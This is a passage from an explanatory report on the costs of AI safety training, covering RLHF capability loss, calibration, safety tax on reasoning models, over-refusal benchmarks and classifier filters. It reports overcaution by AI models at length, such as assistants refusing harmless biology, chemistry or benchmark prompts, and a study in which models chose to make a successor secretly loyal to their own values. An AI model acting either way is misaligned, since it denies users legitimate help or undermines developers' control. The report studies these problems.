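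| Exam (multiple-choice questions) | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP art history | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| Average of all exams | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Any single row is weak evidence. The scores are consistent with a GRE section of 40 questions and an SAT section of 58, so the GRE gain would be only four questions and the SAT loss only three. The average across rows is better evidence, and it supports OpenAI's conclusion that this training did not substantially change the base model's capability.

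OpenAI did not make the same comparison for questions that require a written answer, because its way of collecting those answers probably favored a model that follows instructions. GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, however, rose after RLHF. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it said that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, but that the gap was large after RLHF. A base model can repeat popular misconceptions because people often write them down. Assistant training may therefore have led GPT-4 to use knowledge it already had.

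### Forgetting

A model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so an update that improves its performance on one can damage its performance on another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Bai and colleagues pointed to earlier findings that larger models learn more efficiently from fine-tuning and forget much less. They expected this to explain part of their results but did not test it directly. One possible reason for the difference between larger and smaller models is that original training has already taught a larger model what a good answer looks like, so fine-tuning has less to change.

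In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked how abilities changed during training in OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. They first instruction-tuned the model, then trained it in rounds on the responses that a reward model scored highest among several. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. The baseline was the instruction-tuned model, so these results exclude any earlier losses from instruction tuning.

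Their best remedy was surprisingly simple. Let $\theta_0$ stand for the model's parameters before the feedback training and θ for the same parameters afterwards. The developer uses a weighted average of the two,

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta,$$

where α lies between 0 and 1. If a particular parameter moved from 0.2 to 0.6 during training and α is 0.5, the final model uses 0.4. This requires no further training, and a developer can try many values of α. Lin and colleagues compared it with stopping early, with penalties for changing the parameters, and with several other methods. At most levels of reward, averaging preserved more of the old abilities.

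Every method they tried also gave up some of the reward, so averaging improves the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it. Replaying text from the original training did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed text as feedback data. That was still only about 0.01% of the original text, which may be too little to preserve everything the model had learned.

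How far a developer pushes the training also matters. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of a training run, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and its starting point. Doubling the gain therefore took about four times the divergence. Divergence and forgetting are different things, but if they rise together, the last improvements in reward will bring the largest losses of ability.

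Recent data only partly support the size explanation. In a study of safety training as continual learning, Sun and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5 assistant models of three sizes on about 10,000 safety examples. They used either supervised training or direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The scores below are from IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as a word limit.

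| Parameters | Before safety training | After supervised training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 22.6 | 17.2 | 16.1 |
| 3 billion | 54.7 | 51.4 | 52.5 |
| 7 billion | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.2 |

The loss from DPO shrank from 6.5 points to 2.2 and then 1.1 as the models grew. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more than either of the others with supervised training. Larger size seems to reduce the loss, but it did not do so with every training method.

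Sun and colleagues try to prevent the damage while it is happening. At each step of training, the gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters. Their method estimates which directions matter for general abilities, using a few hundred ordinary examples, and removes those directions from the safety update:

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_j \langle g, u_j\rangle\, u_j,$$

where *g* is the safety gradient and the $u_j$ are perpendicular directions of length one that matter for general abilities. Imagine a model with two parameters, in which safety training calls for a change of (3, −1) and general ability depends on the second parameter. The method changes the parameters by (3, 0) instead.

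When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went through supervised safety training and then DPO, its IFEval score fell from 64.3 to 51.9 without the correction and to 64.0 with it. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, the score fell from 73.5 to 72.1 without the correction and to 70.6 with it. So the method protected some abilities better than others, and Sun and colleagues claim only that it approximately preserves the chosen ones. In a test with supervised training alone, the correction lengthened the run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general data took over 4 hours.

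### Confidence and accuracy

Exam scores count right answers and ignore how sure the model was. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of right answers. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

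$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an idea of how large the gaps can be. On questions from US medical licensing exams, when GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 to its answers, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. A doctor could make some use of the first model's confidence and none of the second's. (This compares two generations of models, so it does not isolate the effect of assistant training.)

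OpenAI isolated the effect of RLHF on GPT-4's calibration by comparing the model before and after that training. According to Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, a secondary summary of OpenAI's findings, the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice benchmarks and RLHF made its calibration worse. The same training left the average exam score unchanged, so a developer who looked only at the exam results would have missed the decline in calibration.

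A simple calculation shows why training for reward can have this effect. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the evidence available to the model makes B right with a probability of 70%. Next-token training encourages the model to give B a probability of 0.7. Now suppose the model instead receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers B with probability *p*, its expected reward is

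$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which is highest at *p* = 1. Training pushes the model towards answering B every time, and its probability then no longer reflects the 30% chance that B is wrong. A KL penalty limits the shift but does not reverse it.

The damage may be easy to repair for a developer with access to the model's probabilities, who can rescale them using questions with known answers. Someone who reads only the text of a chat can't do this.

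### Variety

The same pressure can make a model's writing more uniform. For RLHF with the KL penalty described earlier, the ideal end point of training is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

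Suppose a user asks for a bear's name for a children's story, and the instruction-tuned model is equally likely to pick any of ten names. The reward model scores one name a single point above the other nine, so labelers would choose it over any one of them about 73% of the time. The trained model uses that name 23% of the time with β at 1, but 94% of the time with β at 0.2. At the lower setting, a mild preference among labelers leads the model to give almost everyone the same name.

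Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF helped models cope with unfamiliar inputs but considerably reduced the variety of their outputs compared with supervised tuning. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) looked for tasks where this loss of variety would matter. The aligned models tended to favor 7 when asked for random numbers. In rock-paper-scissors, some became almost completely predictable in certain situations, which an opponent could exploit. The aligned models' creative writing was more pleasant than the base models' but less original.

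Whether the loss of variety in a model's answers matters depends on the task. Variety doesn't help with factual questions such as the boiling point of water, and a company that runs a help desk may prefer one good answer to ten different ones. But the loss does matter to a novelist looking for ideas, or to a researcher who uses a model to simulate a range of opinions. The usual benchmarks don't measure this loss because they score one answer at a time.

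### Reasoning models

Most leading models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers strengthen this ability with further training, which can weaken earlier safeguards. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable to safety failures as other models.

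Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* with Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing any parameters. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes tested, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The difference at 8 billion was small enough to be due to chance.

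A developer who trains for reasoning first may therefore have to restore safety afterwards, which can damage the reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Safety Tax*. They trained models to reason, then trained them for safety on either SafeChain, a dataset of safe responses that include reasoning, or DirectRefusal, a dataset of plain refusals. SafeChain significantly lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. DirectRefusal made the models safer than SafeChain did but lowered accuracy more.

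Huang and colleagues guessed that the SafeChain dataset would do less damage to DeepSeek-32B than to other models, because a closely related reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, had produced the dataset's responses. But SafeChain also reduced DeepSeek-32B's harmfulness by less than it did for others. A smaller loss of accuracy is no advantage if safety also improves less, and readers can miss this in studies that report only the loss of accuracy.

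Researchers have since proposed many ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews some of them, including training on shorter safety explanations and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²*, by Sun and colleagues, reports some of the strongest results. Its method trains on safety and reasoning problems together. Like the method above, it corrects the safety gradient, but only when that gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient. The table compares SAVeR² with STAR-1, which trains on 1,000 selected examples of safe reasoning. The scores are averages over five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

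| Parameters | Before safety training | After STAR-1 | After SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 68.7 | 73.8 |

SAVeR² also improved safety more. At 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 82.8 with STAR-1 and to 92.8 with SAVeR². The remaining loss of 0.7 points in ability is too small to interpret, because one of the five ability tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, and one more right answer would raise the five-test average by almost 0.7. Within that average, the score on one of the coding tests fell further, from 39.8 to 33.7.

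Sun and colleagues then applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. This is one of the few published tests on a model near the size of a leading one. The model's MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The run used 1,024 processors, so a developer has to consider the computation as well as the lower score.

Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small model with strong mathematics scores, on only 30 prompts. At each step, they created 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored the copies' responses for safety and helpfulness, and moved the model's parameters towards the copies that scored higher. They also pulled the parameters back towards their original values. Training reduced unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems (92.5% instead of 93.0%).

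Latif and colleagues also tried GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning common in training reasoning models. It left unsafe responses almost unchanged, at 15.2%, and the model solved ten fewer of the 200 problems. The two methods used different amounts of training data, so the results do not show which algorithm is better. They trained each version only once, tested ability only on mathematics, and used the same AI model to score the training responses and judge the final test.

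Together these results suggest that much of the safety tax on reasoning comes from adding safety at the end, with data unlike the rest of the training data. When Sun and colleagues left the reasoning problems out of SAVeR²'s training, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 93.1 to 90.6, and safety did not improve. A developer who controls the whole process can mix safety and reasoning data from the beginning, but someone who downloads a finished model and tries to make it safer has fewer options and may lose more of its reasoning ability.

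### Alignment before assistant training

Developers can also try to influence a model's behavior before assistant training starts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that language models learn how an AI behaves partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive or rebel. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, about 1% of the text was artificial articles, stories and textbook passages, added to show an AI facing a high-stakes choice and behaving well.

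The researchers then gave the models several thousand scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios from sources that the researchers had not used to write the documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. After assistant training, the rates were 34% and 9% when the instructions told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

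The table shows the loss in ability after assistant training, as percentages of correct answers. The average covers seven tests, four of which appear here.

| When the documents were added | Average | School science | Everyday physics | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49 | 85 | 66 | 35 | 53 |
| Throughout the original training | 45 | 74 | 55 | 30 | 51 |
| Only in the last tenth of it | 47 | 83 | 58 | 37 | 47 |
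| In a short extra stage at the end | 47 | 83 | 63 | 36 | 47 |

The drop of four points out of 49 is about 8% of the score. Tice and colleagues describe this as a minimal safety tax, but a company that competes on benchmarks would probably disagree. The true figure could be higher or lower, because each full training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor and the researchers could not repeat the runs to see how much scores vary by chance. The ordinary text came from a collection whose makers had tuned it for several of these tests, so almost any addition might have lowered the scores a little.

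The extra stage at the end used only 1 billion tokens, half of them from the new documents, so a developer could try the method on an existing base model without training a new one. The evidence for its benefit is still limited because the models were tested on choosing the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Tice and colleagues also say that their models are well behind the frontier and that their assistant training was simpler than what leading companies use.

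If developers adopt the method, the tax will also become harder to measure, because the base model's scores will already include part of it and comparing an assistant with its own base model will miss that part.

### What outsiders can check

Most of the losses in this section were measured in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which university researchers or small teams trained as assistants using fairly simple recipes. Bai and colleagues' footnote is a reason to expect smaller losses in frontier models. Testing this requires access to the base model, the finished assistant and preferably the stages between them.

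Some developers release the versions of a model from each stage of training. This let Latif and colleagues track safety across twelve versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from the base model through supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning. They found that safety did not improve steadily. In one branch, the share of unsafe answers on a test of harmful requests fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after supervised training, then rose to 3.9% by the end. They could test only the finished versions of the three commercial models in the same audit.

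OpenAI's exam comparison, from March 2023, is unusual because it shows results from before and after assistant training for a model that led the field. Even then, OpenAI said little else about how it had built GPT-4, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives competition and safety as the reasons. In the system card, a companion document about GPT-4's risks, OpenAI deliberately compared two other versions of the model and left out the base model. Outsiders who have only the finished assistant can measure how good it is, but not how much the training improved or worsened it.

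## Refusing harmless requests

An assistant can keep all its abilities and still become less useful if it refuses harmless requests. Most ability tests don't detect this loss, because a question about grammar or algebra gives a model no reason to refuse. The alignment tax here is the legitimate help that an assistant trained only to be helpful would give and a more cautious one withholds.

### Why the two goals conflict

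Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons for Anthropic's early assistants. For the first set, paid crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the second, the crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful of the two. Bai and colleagues then treated the more harmful response as the worse one in training.

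The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, from all of one to all of the other in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one set did much worse on the other than guessing, which would have got about half the comparisons right, so it must have learned something that made it favor the wrong responses. A refusal such as "I can't answer that" is usually judged the less helpful response but the more harmless one. A reward model that has learned only to give refusals low scores will therefore repeatedly pick the wrong response to harmful requests.

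Mixing the two sets mostly solved this problem, and larger models were less affected by an uneven mixture. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggested that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, part of the conflict comes from failing to tell these requests apart, and that part should shrink as models improve.

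The finished assistants had the same problem. Some early versions recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores very well on harmlessness, while helpfulness takes much longer to learn, so training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. The data made this worse because crowdworkers had picked out the more harmful responses, so the assistants learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They could not leave out the harmlessness training, because the assistants trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful responses.

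### A limit on harm instead of a fixed weight

A developer who adds a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score has to decide how much weight to give each. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) set a limit on harm and let training find the weight. They asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers agreed on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the harmlessness rankings, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

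The helpfulness rankings train a reward model *R*. The safety rankings, together with a label of safe or unsafe for each response, train a cost model *C*, which gives harmful responses a score above zero and harmless ones a score below it. The assistant then learns to maximize

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)$$

for a request *x* and response *y*. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

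A large weight λ on the cost can make an assistant refuse harmless requests, as an invented example shows. Suppose a full answer to a harmful request has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The answer scores 3 − 2λ and the refusal scores λ, so the assistant learns to refuse once λ is above 1. Now suppose a gardener asks how to kill weeds, and the cost model mistakenly gives the answer a cost of 0.5. The answer scores 3 − 0.5λ, and a refusal, which still scores λ, beats it once λ is above 2. With any weight between 1 and 2, the assistant refuses the harmful request and answers the gardener, but with a weight of 5 it refuses both.

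Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even moderate weights did worse than the adjustable one. After three rounds of their method, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on their test prompts. Human judges also found the final version more helpful than the original. But Alpaca had received no feedback training before this, so the gain doesn't show how helpful the model would have become without any limit on harm. The limit also applies to the average across responses, so many very safe responses can offset a few harmful ones.

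### Testing for over-refusal

Over-refusal is a model's refusal of a harmless request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Some contain a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about violence in a video game or the private details of a fictional character. The researchers made small changes to these prompts to produce 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) became a question about killing a person. A model that refuses everything or answers everything will do badly on one of the two sets.

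Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 21.6% in part. It warned the user who wanted a can of coke that the request was harmful and illegal. Without Meta's original system prompt, it refused 14% outright. A small model from Mistral refused fewer than 1% but also complied with the most unsafe prompts. GPT-4 struck the best balance, refusing 6.4% of the safe prompts outright and all but one of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were reacting to particular words.

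Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, tested for the same fault on a much larger scale. They had one language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each as five harmless ones, then kept the rewrites that a majority of three other models classified as safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models refused. The table shows the share of the hard subset that older and newer models refused.

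| Developer | Older model | Refused | Newer model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, first 2023 version | 57.4% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 version | 12.7% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

These figures exaggerate everyday over-refusal, because prompts were selected for the subset based on whether models refused them. Some of the refusals may also be correct. Cui and colleagues calculated that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed their check, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, could be harmful, and models are especially likely to refuse those.

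A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a lower tax, either. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). The 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused far fewer harmless prompts than its predecessor. OpenAI achieved this by giving up some protection against harmful prompts, only 62% of which the new version refused.

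Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models refused few of the harmless prompts in the classic over-refusal tests, which by August 2026 had become too easy to reveal much. Developers seem to have largely stopped their models from refusing requests over a single alarming word. The requests that models still refused only some of the time tended to ask for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, and some were controversial rather than plainly harmless.

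### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a different kind of safety training, which it had used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to answer a request or to refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argued that this works badly for dual-use requests, where the information has both legitimate and harmful uses. A question about a virus may come from a student or from someone planning an attack, and a general answer may be safe even when a detailed one is not. A model that can only comply or refuse will either turn the student away or risk helping the attacker.

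Their method grades the answer instead of the request. Each response receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is

$$r = h \times s.$$

Suppose a complete answer to a dual-use question is very helpful but clearly unsafe (*h* = 1, *s* = 0.1), and a bare refusal is safe but nearly useless (*h* = 0.1, *s* = 1). Both earn 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and so earn 0.6. Explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives also raises the helpfulness score.

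To isolate the effect of safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model judge the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, it scored slightly higher on harmless and dual-use prompts and more than a point higher on malicious ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from better refusals. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2, so a model can gain a point without doing any more of what the user asked.

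These helpfulness scores also leave out every answer that the judge considered unsafe. In one example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave a user the electrical figures for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge. GPT-5 withheld them, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. A licensed firework operator would have found o3's answer more useful, but that answer would not count towards o3's average helpfulness score if the judge marked it unsafe.

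A separate comparison by human reviewers avoids this gap because it includes unsafe answers. The reviewers compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behavior and found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version 30% of the time. The rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained ones. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, automated scoring rated the two versions equally safe and the safe-completion version about half a point more helpful. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, but they are good evidence that the older training had reduced helpfulness more than its level of safety required. Researchers have since tried related methods. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, leaves the decision to refuse unchanged and tries to make the refusal more useful.

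### What filters cost

Developers can also screen requests and answers with classifiers, separate models that block anything they classify as harmful. Filtering does not change the assistant's abilities, but it takes extra computation and blocks some harmless conversations. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic's 2025 evaluation found that they raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Leike had thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Anthropic still deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

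Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both refusals of harmless requests and the computation needed for screening. In an intermediate version, a small classifier checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of the total, to a larger classifier that uses three times as much computation. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user. If checking everything with the larger classifier takes 1 unit of computation, this arrangement takes 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43. The final version replaces the small classifier with a simple calculation on numbers the assistant has already produced while writing its answer.

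The final system flagged 0.05% of conversations in real traffic. It used less than a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier, which used about 50% more than the previous generation. If the earlier overhead of about 23% applies to that previous generation, the new overhead is a little under 1%, though this estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models. Even so, the safeguard went from needing substantial extra computation to needing very little within about a year, which supports Christiano's view that researchers should work on reducing the alignment tax.

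A small rate of false alarms can still affect many people, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of them and 0.4% of the rest. It blocks 950 harmful requests and 3,996 harmless ones, so about four in five blocked requests are harmless. The table varies the two assumptions.

| Harmful requests per million | Harmless requests blocked, as a rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of everything blocked |
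|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 950 | 3,996 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 9.5 | 4,000 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 9.5 | 500 | 98% |

This affects the average customer very little, since even the worse filter allows more than 99% of harmless requests. But some kinds of harmless request are blocked far more often than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder test. If 10,000 of the million requests in the example were chemistry questions as hard as GPQA's, and the filter blocked them at the same rate, they alone would account for about 2,600 of the blocked requests. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so a developer can reduce them by spending more on computation.

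Either the model or the service around it can refuse a request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates the two kinds of refusal for 200 prompts. The service blocked 9.5% of the prompts for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and 3% for versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Qwen had no service-level blocks.

Some monitoring costs money without blocking anyone. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment whenever outside customers use it with tools, and *Exstill* reports that OpenAI acknowledges this takes significant computation.

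### Biology and security work

The 2026 results for specialists are far worse than the averages suggest. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on prompts from biological research. In the baseline version of the test, Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless prompts in 55 of 60 attempts (91.7%), though there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. Across all the prompts in that version, some of them borderline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6% of the time, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% and DeepSeek R1 never did. Refusal rates also depended on how the prompts were framed. In four other versions, DeepSeek R1 refused between 4.4% and 31.1% of the time, and Mistral Large 3 refused 35.6% of the time in one version and never in the other three. Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 80.6% of the time in every version. The Mistral and DeepSeek models may refuse less only because their safeguards are weak, but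 a biologist with a harmless question still has a reason to prefer them, and some users in this position turn to models with no restrictions.

A model can be cautious without refusing this often. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models declined to assess biological sequences, some of which coded for toxins.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
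| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxin sequences as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless ones. Models rarely refuse some kinds of laboratory work. On *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests how well models reason about and modify laboratory procedures, Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of 1,490 requests. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% of them and scored zero on each, so its refusals lowered its measured performance.

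Anthropic's restrictions on harmful cyber content have had a larger effect on test scores. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate an environment in text. Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items, Claude Opus 5 refused 64%, and their successors Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused about 41%. The cyber restrictions caused more than 99% of these refusals, and no other developer's model refused any items. Opus 5.5 was right on about 45% of the items it answered, and Fable 5 on 37%. Counting refusals as failures lowers these scores to about 26% and 7%. The scores on answered items may overstate or understate the models' ability, since the refused items may have been harder or easier than the rest.

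Newer models sometimes refuse more than older ones. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes an experiment in which models choose between a sure option and a gamble. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused no requests, but Opus 5.5 refused so many that the researchers had to exclude it from their analysis. On one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did, although the choice was the same. The researchers could not establish the cause, because Anthropic's filter returns a refusal code with no explanation.

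## Safety methods in machine learning that cost a lot

Assistant training is a favorable case for the hope that alignment will be cheap, because customers wanted what it added. Even the safety tax on reasoning models usually lowered test scores by only a few points. Some older safety methods cost far more. If the conditional forecast is right that developers tend to drop costly methods they aren't required to use, these methods should be rare in products.

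### Image classifiers that withstand attack

An image classifier is a model that sorts pictures into categories. An attacker can often make one fail by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the usual defense is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the small change to each picture that most increases the model's error, and then adjusts the model to do better on the altered pictures. The developer looks for the parameters θ that minimize

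$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|u\|_\infty \le b} L(x+u,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

where *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *L* the model's error, *u* the change and *b* the most that any pixel value may change. Ordinary training minimizes the same error with *u* set to zero.

The search makes training slower. If it takes seven steps, each picture needs about eight rounds of computation, compared with one in ordinary training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) noted in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robust training may also need more data, and asked whether a developer who accepted both drawbacks would get a classifier that was better in every other way. They found that adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered pictures when there were few training pictures, but reduced it when there were many.

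To explain the loss, they constructed an artificial task in which it is unavoidable. A classifier has to tell two classes apart. One strong feature points to the right class 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each with a mean of 0.03 towards the right class and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them is barely better than chance. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points to the right class 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way will learn to rely on it.

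If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06, the weak features lean the wrong way by 0.03, and a classifier that relies on them is almost always wrong. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

No classifier can do much better on both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. A classifier that is wrong in only 1% of ordinary cases can be wrong in at most a fifth of the 5% where the strong feature is misleading, so it must usually follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. An attacker can create the same disagreement in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, and the classifier will then be right at most a fifth of the time. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.2 × 95%, or 19%. If its ordinary accuracy falls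 from 99% to 96%, this limit rises to 76%.

More data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the task. But people recognize a cat in a real photograph despite tiny changes to the pixels, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust may well exist for photographs, even if it is hard to find through training.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides a model's error under attack into ordinary error and boundary error. Boundary error comes from pictures that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the boundary between categories for an attacker to push them across. The paper's training method, TRADES, trades one kind of error against the other.

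The table uses results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, as of April 2026. The results are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker may change each color value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Adversarial training, 2017 method | 87.1% | 44.0% | 43.1% |
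| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% | 31.8% |
| Ordinary and robust networks combined, 2024 | 95.2% | 69.7% | 25.5% |
| Most robust model, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 20.0% |

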